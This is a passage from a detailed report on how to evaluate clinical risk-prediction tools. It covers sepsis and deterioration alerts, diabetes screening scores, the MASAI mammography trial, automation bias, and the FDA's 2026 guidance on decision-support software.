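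That 20% may slightly understate the model's performance, because doctors sometimes order a lactate test or a culture as a precaution, without really suspecting sepsis. The model also had fewer test results to use early in a stay. But it used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly detected the doctors' own suspicions. The standard checks that Riley and colleagues recommend for a validation dataset include whether every input will be available when the clinic intends to use the model.

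In emergency departments, counting late alerts can also make a model look more useful than it is. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The first Epic model sent an alert at some point in 41% of the visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%.

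The second version depends less on the doctors. In the four-system study, its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order. Using the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model, Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they counted only scores from before cultures or antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

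A check-up tool that reads the patient's whole record can rely on signs that a doctor already suspects the disease. For example, a repeat glucose test or a referral to a dietitian predicts a diabetes diagnosis very well because doctors order them when they already suspect diabetes. To test such a tool fairly, the developer should cut off each record just before the first sign of suspicion and report how many of the remaining cases the tool still finds.

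### One model, several scores

A hospital model may produce hundreds of predictions for one patient, and researchers have to decide which of them to count. Lichtner compared three common schemes on the Berlin patients:

- A fixed-horizon evaluation uses one prediction per patient, made a set time before sepsis begins, such as six hours.
- A peak-score evaluation uses the highest prediction from any time before onset.
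- A continuous evaluation uses every hourly prediction and counts it as correct if it is high and sepsis begins within six hours, or if it is low and sepsis does not.

The same network had an AUC of 0.61 with the fixed horizon and 0.67 with the continuous scheme. The peak-score AUC was close to the continuous one, but it rose when the researchers matched the length of observation in patients with and without sepsis. A longer stay gives a model more chances to produce a high score by luck, so a difference in length of stay can distort the comparison. Lichtner prefers the continuous scheme because it resembles how staff monitor patients.

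The gap can be much larger. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model silently in three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining. When they used only the peak score from each hospitalisation, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they also simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53.

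Tuttle and colleagues argue that the peak method is biased because it uses only the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, ignoring earlier false alarms, but uses the whole stay for everyone else. But their hourly result may be unusually low. Dutta and colleagues and the four-system study also assessed individual predictions, and found AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions covering the next four to twelve hours. Both used locally retrained models, which probably explains some of the difference.

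The definition of the disease and the mix of patients can also change the result. In the silent run at Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With the definition that gave 0.89 for all patients, the AUC was 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the others.

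A check-up tool normally makes one prediction per visit, so evaluators seldom have to choose between peak and hourly scores. The mix of patients in the validation data still affects the AUC. A diabetes score will have a higher AUC on data that include many slim people in their twenties than on data limited to the people aged 40 to 74 whom the clinic will see.

### How many people does a test need?

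Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for measuring sensitivity that can be written as

positive cases needed = s × (1 − s) ÷ (m ÷ 1.96)²

where s is the expected sensitivity and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points,

0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 1.96)² ≈ 138 cases

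At 4% prevalence, a study would need to give the blood test to about 3,460 people to find 138 cases. Halving the margin of error would require testing four times as many people.

A study that recruits everyone who attends would need about 34,600 people to get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and has the same prevalence. Recruiting extra people from that group would require far fewer participants overall, since 3,460 of its members are enough.

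Sensitivity isn't the only measure that needs precision. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out four more calculations and recommend using the largest answer. Two are for calibration. The first estimates the ratio of observed to predicted cases:

people needed = (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × SE²)

SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. Estimating the ratio to within a factor of 1.2 with 95% confidence requires an SE of ln(1.2) ÷ 1.96, or 0.093. At 4% prevalence, that takes about 2,770 people. The second calculation is for the calibration slope, which is the b in the recalibration formula and should equal 1. The other two are for the AUC and net benefit.

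For the diabetes score, with an AUC of 0.83, the calculations give roughly these numbers.

| Measure | Margin of error | People | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, if it is 90% | 5 points | 3,460 | 138 |
| Sensitivity, if it is 80% | 5 points | 6,150 | 246 |
| Observed ÷ predicted cases | A factor of 1.2 | 2,770 | 111 |
| Calibration slope | 0.15 | 3,230 | 129 |
| AUC | 0.05 | 1,690 | 68 |
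| Net benefit at a 5% threshold, as a share of the maximum possible | 0.1 | 2,650 | 106 |

The calibration slope depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. The figure here assumes that the log-odds follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without diabetes. Riley and colleagues call this assumption a last resort, so a developer who has the model's actual predictions should use them instead.

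Older rules of thumb set a minimum of 100 or 200 positive cases for any model, which is often too few. For a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, Riley and colleagues calculated a minimum of 949 people, 408 of whom would deteriorate. They also simulated studies of only 100 patients with perfectly calibrated predictions. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from near zero in some studies to about 30% in others. A clinic relying on one of those studies could easily reject a good model, and a small study of a bad model can be just as misleading by making it look good.

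### What a validation should report

The AUC alone gives little information about which patients a model will miss. In the silent run near Boston, the model had a higher AUC for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75). Yet at a threshold of 25, it found only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. Sepsis was rare in young patients, so few of them reached the threshold. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity in that group is wide, at about 24% to 49%.

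A clinic considering a check-up tool should therefore ask for these results at the threshold it plans to use:

- the dates and places of the test, the number of people and positive cases, and the number of people the model could not score
- the counts of true detections, missed detections, false alarms and people correctly left unflagged
- sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with 95% intervals
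- how many people below the threshold had the reference test, and how the researchers chose them
- a calibration curve that is precise near the threshold, and the ratio of observed to predicted cases
- net benefit compared with testing everyone and testing no one
- all of these by age, sex and ethnic group, with the number of positive cases in each group

Developers often have most of these figures already. If they have only the AUC and accuracy, the clinic can't work out how many patients the tool would miss.

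### Does every clinic have to test?

Wong, Currey and colleagues cite an article titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and the Epic results support that view. The first version's AUC varied by 0.18 among nine hospitals, and the second version needed very different thresholds at four hospitals. No single study can rule out dataset shift at another clinic or in a later year, so calling a model "validated" makes little sense without saying where, when and for whom.

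Testing a tool at every clinic also has serious drawbacks. A clinic that does 1,000 check-ups a year would need about three and a half years to find 138 people with undiagnosed diabetes, and by then its patients or the software might have changed. Many clinics also have nobody who can do the analysis. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to support data scientists for this work. The editorial also warned that hospitals may be unable to validate complex models themselves, which puts more responsibility on developers to publish their results or share code and data.

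Instead of each clinic running its own large study, a developer or health service can get precise estimates of a model's performance from one large study across many clinics, and report how much the results vary between them. Riley and colleagues argue that each good result in a new setting makes it more likely that the model will work in untested ones. If sensitivity stays between 78% and 83% across 30 varied clinics, a similar clinic has much less reason to run a full study than if sensitivity ranges from 40% to 90%.

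Each clinic then needs only a check large enough to catch a serious failure. In a silent run of 1,000 check-ups, the diabetes score should flag about 27% of people, give or take three percentage points. If it flags 10%, something is probably wrong with the inputs or the patients differ from those in the large study. The clinic can discover this without blood tests. A normal share of flags doesn't show that the score is flagging the right people, so the clinic should also give the blood test to everyone in the run if it can. If the score found only 13 of the 40 people with diabetes, about the same share as the first Epic model found at Michigan, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be roughly 20% to 48%. That is too wide for a research paper but enough to reject a tool that should find 80%.

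Some formal work supports smaller tests. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Riley (2025) calculates how much a larger sample would improve the decision about whether to use a model. In an example with the covid-19 model, this approach required far fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. It suits a clinic that only has to choose between using a tool and testing everyone. It is less suitable when doctors will show patients their predicted risks, because those risks must be accurate even where they don't change the decision.

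## Does using a tool lead to fewer missed cases?

Validation shows whether a tool flags the right people, but a flag doesn't help a patient until somebody acts on it. Suppose the diabetes score flags 320 of the 400 people with undiagnosed diabetes, as before. If doctors order the blood test for only 60% of flagged patients, and only 80% of those patients take it, the clinic finds 154 cases, or 38% of the 400, even though the score's sensitivity is still 80%. The score reduces misses only if the clinic would have found fewer than 154 cases without it.

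To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors have the tool with similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally by choosing at random who gets it. Such trials are much rarer than validation studies, and several have had disappointing results.

### An accurate score that changed one treatment plan

RISKINDEX is a machine-learning score that uses age, sex and routine blood results to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. Researchers in Maastricht randomly assigned 1,303 patients to usual care with or without the score. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' impressions. But doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose scores they saw, and 45 patients died in each group.

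The doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan. It was higher than they expected for about a quarter of patients, so it often gave them new information. But a high risk of death doesn't show what is wrong or which treatment would help. The trial took place in one emergency department and was too small to measure most clinical effects. However, the score changed only one plan in 644, so it is unlikely to save many lives.

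A diabetes score has an advantage here, because a flag leads to a specific test and a positive test leads to treatment.

### Stethoscopes that stayed in the drawer

The trial closest to a check-up took place in British general practice. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a stethoscope with software designed to detect heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. They randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Together, the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients (Hinze, *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*).

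After a year, Kelshiker and colleagues found no increase in heart failure diagnoses. The diagnosis rate in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of about 13 each. That is fewer than one examination for every 50 registered patients, so the overall rate would have been hard to raise even with a perfect device.

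Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) led instead with the finding that doctors who used the device found more heart failure. But those doctors chose which patients to use it on. A doctor is more likely to use a new stethoscope on a breathless patient, and breathless patients are more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. The comparison between practices, called an intention-to-treat analysis, avoids this problem because it includes all their patients, whether or not anyone used the device on them.

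The device also has to find cases that doctors would otherwise miss. StatsChat (2026) points out that a doctor can detect the most important abnormal rhythm by taking a pulse. Health Tech World attributes the overall result to inconsistent use, which is plausible, but the trial can't show that more use would have helped. Check-up software that calculates a score for everyone would avoid low use, though doctors could still ignore the score.

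### MASAI and the cancers found between screenings

The largest body of trial evidence on missed cases comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

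The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening round, or within two years for women with no further screening scheduled. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan and others grew afterwards, so the count is an imperfect measure of misses. But it includes the cancers that matter most, because interval cancers tend to be aggressive. The table's counts of all interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

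| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers accepted an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher, or about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The measured ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20.

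The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers, but it doesn't establish a real reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and a difference of 11 cancers between groups this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). If the ratio between the groups stayed at 0.88, a trial would need more than 570,000 women to rule out no difference. Lund University's announcement reported the 12% under a headline that included the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases", and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also treated it as a real reduction.

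The difference looks larger for aggressive cancers, with 27% fewer in the AI group, but a rough 95% interval runs from 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present the comparisons for aggressive cancers only as descriptive.

This mistake is common in reports of screening trials. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL*, the geneticist Richard Houlston criticises the company for stressing favourable trends in the NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test for cancer, even though the trial missed its main goal of showing a significant reduction in late-stage cancers. MASAI met its main goal of ruling out a large increase in interval cancers, but the headlines described a reduction.

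### Does higher sensitivity mean fewer misses?

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and it seems to settle the question in favour of AI. The calculation behind it is less reassuring. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply these counts:

AI-supported reading: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

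standard reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the 76 would probably not have appeared in that time. Some would have been found at a later screening, and others may have been harmless, and so overdiagnosed.

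Both kinds raise measured sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers. If AI had prevented none and the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement would remain.

Some evidence suggests that the additional cancers matter. Lund University describes them as mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. However, a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds could help show whether AI found dangerous cancers early or overdiagnosed harmless ones, because only early detection of dangerous cancers should reduce the number found later in the AI-screened group.

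MASAI still gives a health service good reason to consider AI-supported reading, because radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% without a large rise in interval cancers or any rise in false alarms. The trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers have not yet shown whether fewer women die as a result.

The result applies only partly to check-ups. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, including those with low AI scores. If a clinic uses a diabetes score to decide who gets a blood test, people with low scores have no such backup. Diabetes diagnosed between check-ups is the equivalent of an interval cancer, and a clinic could count those cases in the same way.

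### Do hospital alerts save lives?

Hospitals use similar models to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of its study with Rutgers University on the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a score passed 60, the software sent a message directly to the phones of the rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who go to patients in danger. It sent no message if the patient was already in intensive care or had set off a similar alert in the past six hours, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026).

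The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, the team was called to see 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and 18.6% died in hospital, down from 23.1%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Staff clearly responded to these alerts, unlike the Maastricht doctors. But comparing patients before and after a launch can't separate the alert's effect from anything else that changed. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the health system was finishing its move to Epic's record software while it prepared the alerts. The hospitals also trained staff, and the researchers credit the whole package for the fall in deaths.

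The mix of patients counted as high-risk may also have changed. If nurses recorded vital signs more often after the launch, more patients with milder illness would briefly score above 60. Adding 330 milder cases with a 5% death rate to every 1,000 patients like those counted as high-risk before the launch would lower the overall death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without preventing any deaths.

The researchers adjusted for differences in risk, which should remove some of this problem, but adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill.

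*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same index in 9,938 patients at one American hospital, using a stronger comparison. Its regression discontinuity design compared patients whose scores just reached the alert threshold with patients whose scores fell just short. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only the first group got the alert. Alerts reduced the combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive-care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points.

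Two of the three outcomes are decisions by staff, so the benefit may be smaller than it sounds. Fewer rapid response calls counted as a success in this study, while RWJBarnabas presented more calls as a sign that its alerts worked. A nurse and doctor who respond to an alert together may prevent an emergency, or they may handle it themselves without calling the team.

Randomising whole wards gives better evidence. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, of a warning system that analyses what nurses write in the records. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. This is the best evidence here that a warning system can save lives. But a fall of about two-fifths is surprisingly large for an alert, and earlier systems based on vital signs had mixed results.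 Hospitals should therefore want to see the result repeated.

### Gains over a simpler score

A hospital that already uses a warning score needs to know how much a more complex model would improve on it. *Complex models, marginal benefits* used records from 15 Danish hospitals to compare how well an XGBoost model and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which nurses calculate from vital signs, predicted death within 24 hours. The XGBoost model, which also used blood tests and medical history, had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS.

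The practical gain was tiny for most patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which covered about 2.1 million hospital encounters.

| Patients | Extra deaths correctly predicted per 10,000 patients, complex model compared with NEWS |
|---|---|
| All | At most 1.9 |
| Low-risk (NEWS 0 to 4) | 0.9 |
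| High-risk (NEWS 7 or more) | 78.1 |

Yesil's title overstates the result, because the researchers applied the models to old records and no patient received different care. The extra predictions would save lives only if staff could act on them in time. The study does show that a higher AUC can make very little difference in a mostly low-risk population, such as people at a check-up. Undiagnosed diabetes is much more common than death within a day, so the Danish numbers don't apply directly. But a clinic should still ask how many more cases per 10,000 people a complex model would find than its existing simple score.

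### When the doctor believes a wrong result

A tool that doctors ignore leaves care unchanged, but one they trust too much can make it worse. Suppose doctors would have recognised 20 of the diabetes score's 80 missed cases from symptoms such as thirst. If they dismiss the symptoms in 15 of those patients because the score is low, the clinic misses 75 people instead of 60. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it.

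*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the researchers had written but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
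|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in practice, because a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer and the radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers. The figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so they don't show how many of the same scans the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

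Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared radiologists' decisions with and without AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked alone the first time and saw fake AI results the other three times. The researchers had made 12 of those results wrong, including four that cleared patients who needed a scan. The radiologists missed more of these four patients when they saw the wrong results than when they worked alone. The size of the effect is uncertain because each session produced only 24 readings of these patients' X-rays.

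Bernstein and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the errors. In one session, the software drew a box around the area it flagged as suspicious, which gave the radiologists something specific to check. In another, the researchers told them that the AI results would not be kept, so they would not have to justify disagreeing with a permanent record. Both changes reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

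Experience may also help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of harmless brain scans as clear without false AI warnings and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear in both cases. That study tested false alarms, and the mammogram experiment suggests that experience protects readers less well in other tasks.

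Doctors sometimes overrule AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave a second opinion after either a human or an AI had read the scan. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found, so distrust of AI can also lead to missed cases.

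The Maastricht doctors made their own assessment before they saw a score, which should protect against a wrong low result, but they then ignored almost every score, including the correct ones. For check-ups, a better compromise may be to use a high score as a reason to add a blood test, but never to use a low score to cancel one that a clinician wants. The software could also show only the flags, because an unflagged patient is less likely to be mistaken for a healthy one when no low score is displayed.

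### Harm that makes a model look more accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a tool's predictions can appear to improve while the tool is harming patients. A clinic that watches only for worsening predictions might therefore miss the harm.

In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that uses the speed of tumour growth to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and treats only those likely to live longer. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

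Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive six months. Without it, 60 and 20 would survive. The model predicts survival chances of 60% and 40%, and the hospital treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

| | Survivors with slow tumours | Survivors with fast tumours | AUC |
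|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the model had ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as likely to die, and more of them died when treatment was withheld.

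Conversely, a check-up tool's AUC can fall because the tool works well. Suppose 500 people have a 4% risk of a heart attack or stroke and 500 have a 12% risk, and nobody takes a statin. A model identifies the higher-risk half, their doctors prescribe statins, and the drug cuts their risk by a quarter. Events fall from 80 to 65, but the AUC also falls, from 0.64 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a tool that had prevented 15 heart attacks and strokes.

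A falling AUC can also mean that patients are being harmed. If everyone had taken statins before the clinic started using the model, and doctors then stopped them for the lower-risk half, events in that half would rise and the AUC would again fall. A clinic therefore can't interpret a change in the AUC without knowing how it treated patients before it started using the model.

Calibration doesn't show whether a tool helps patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours but only 20% survive, a gap that would alert a careful auditor. But the statin model predicts 12% risk for people whose actual rate is now 9%, and there the gap reflects a benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has done nothing useful, because either nobody's treatment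 changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment had no effect.

Their proofs and simulations cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Most clinics already treat some patients, so changes in AUC will be harder to interpret. The researchers used no patient data, so they don't show how often harmful models look accurate in practice. The underlying problem does occur in hospitals, however. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses records from King's College Hospital in London to show how warning systems already in use can distort the evaluation of new models.

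van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that the best test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the tool to some doctors or clinics at random and compares their patients' outcomes with everyone else's. Randomising whole clinics is useful because a doctor who learns from the tool with one patient may treat the next patient differently too.

For a diabetes score, a trial could compare clinics using the score with clinics using a simpler rule, and give every patient the blood test. If the simpler rule missed 12 cases per 1,000 people and the score missed 8, researchers would need about 9,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. For a ten-year heart-risk score, waiting for heart attacks would take too long. Researchers would probably count how many high-risk people started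 a statin and stayed on it, and use existing drug trials to estimate how many heart attacks that would prevent.

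## What evidence do regulators and clinicians ask for?

A randomised trial can show whether a tool reduces missed cases, but developers can usually sell a risk model without one. The evidence they need depends on the country and on how its law classifies the software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually reviews evidence before a tool goes on sale if the tool is a medical device. If it isn't, or if the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for that kind of tool, clinics can start using it without any regulator having checked how many patients it misses.

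### Is a risk score a medical device?

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors.
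2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first two criteria concern the form of the data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. A formula that uses the facts a nurse collects at a check-up therefore meets both criteria, while a neural network that analyses heart tracings fails the first, however simple its output.

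Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion. An app that used the American Diabetes Association's questionnaire to tell people whether to get a blood test would be a device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk patient software under other policies.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA considers how urgent a decision is, because it reasons that automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider anything else. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can't stop to study how the model works, so software that raises such alerts counts as a device.

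| Tool | Probable position in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year heart risk score, shown to a doctor | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Ordinary check-up data and no urgent decision |
| Diabetes score in an app for patients | Device, though another policy may spare it from review | The user is not a health professional |
| Network that looks for atrial fibrillation in heart tracings | Device | It analyses a signal |
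| Network that scores mammograms | Device | It analyses an image |
| Hospital sepsis alert | Device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |

### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, the heart risk score in the first row would also have been a regulated device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA's statement that a risk score or probability for a specific disease is a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, which fails the third criterion. Software could give a doctor a list of options without FDA review, but software that gave a figure such as 11% was a device.

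The FDA deleted that statement on 6 January 2026, but it did not decide that risk scores meet the third criterion. It still considers that software giving one specific output fails the criterion. Under a policy called enforcement discretion, however, it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff confirmed that the policy covers a single risk score when giving one is clinically appropriate. Such a score is therefore still a device in the FDA's reading of the law, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need.

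In one example from the guidance, which resembles a check-up, software predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software. PREVENT and QRISK3 use similar information, so the FDA would probably treat a program that calculated either of them for a doctor the same way.

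The FDA describes two versions that it would regulate. One adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. The other predicts an event within the next 24 hours, which leaves the doctor too little time to consider the basis for the score.

Many forecasts cover periods between 24 hours and ten years, and the FDA has set no cut-off. It does not intend to regulate software that uses a patient's clinical details to estimate the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. It does regulate software that uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings to predict a hospital admission for heart failure. The Maastricht score, which estimates the risk of death within 31 days, could fall into either group. FDA staff said that use in a hospital, or even in intensive care, does not determine whether software is regulated, and that some 24-hour predictions could still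 meet the fourth criterion.

Law firms disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's January announcements a significant shift, whereas Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes much of the new guidance as a restatement of earlier interpretations. They differ partly because the changes affect some companies more than others. A company that makes mammogram software will see almost no change, but one that makes a diabetes score from routine data may no longer need to show the FDA any evidence.

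### What developers should disclose without a review

The fourth criterion still gives developers a reason to publish evidence. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe

- the intended users and patients
- the required inputs and how staff should obtain them
- the data behind the model, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether they represent the clinic's patients
- the results of validation studies, including groups in which performance was untested or varied widely
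- any missing or unexpected data for the patient being assessed.

In one of the FDA's examples, the agency treats software as a device because a doctor can't review the basis for its advice. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and properly described its purpose and users, but did not disclose which facts the software used, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, or whether the development and validation data were independent. Doctors also couldn't see what had influenced each recommendation.

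A clinic can use this when it buys a tool. If a developer says its diabetes score needs no FDA review but won't describe the training data or validation results, the developer has undermined its own case for the exemption.

But the recommendations are much weaker than the validation checklist earlier in this report. They set no minimum for sensitivity or the number of positive cases, and don't mention calibration. They also aren't binding, so developers may use another approach if it lets doctors review the basis for the advice. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA asks for less detail in the 2026 version than in the 2022 one, because it now wants developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first. Doctors are more likely to read a short summary, but it can easily leave out how many unflagged patients had a blood test.

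The inputs need checking as well. In a separate change in January, the FDA let companies sell more types of wearable products for general wellness without review, including some that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose. If a nurse enters a watch reading that is too low into a heart risk formula, the formula will underestimate the patient's risk, as with home blood pressure readings.

### For and against the change

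Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), these critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee and believed the conditions held back useful software. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson objects to the idea that software can "direct" a doctor, as if the doctor had no choice.

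The old rule also favored lists of options over the most useful kind of output, an estimate of how likely the disease is. Doctors used the Framingham scores as published formulas for decades, and regulating the same arithmetic once a computer does it is hard to justify on safety grounds.

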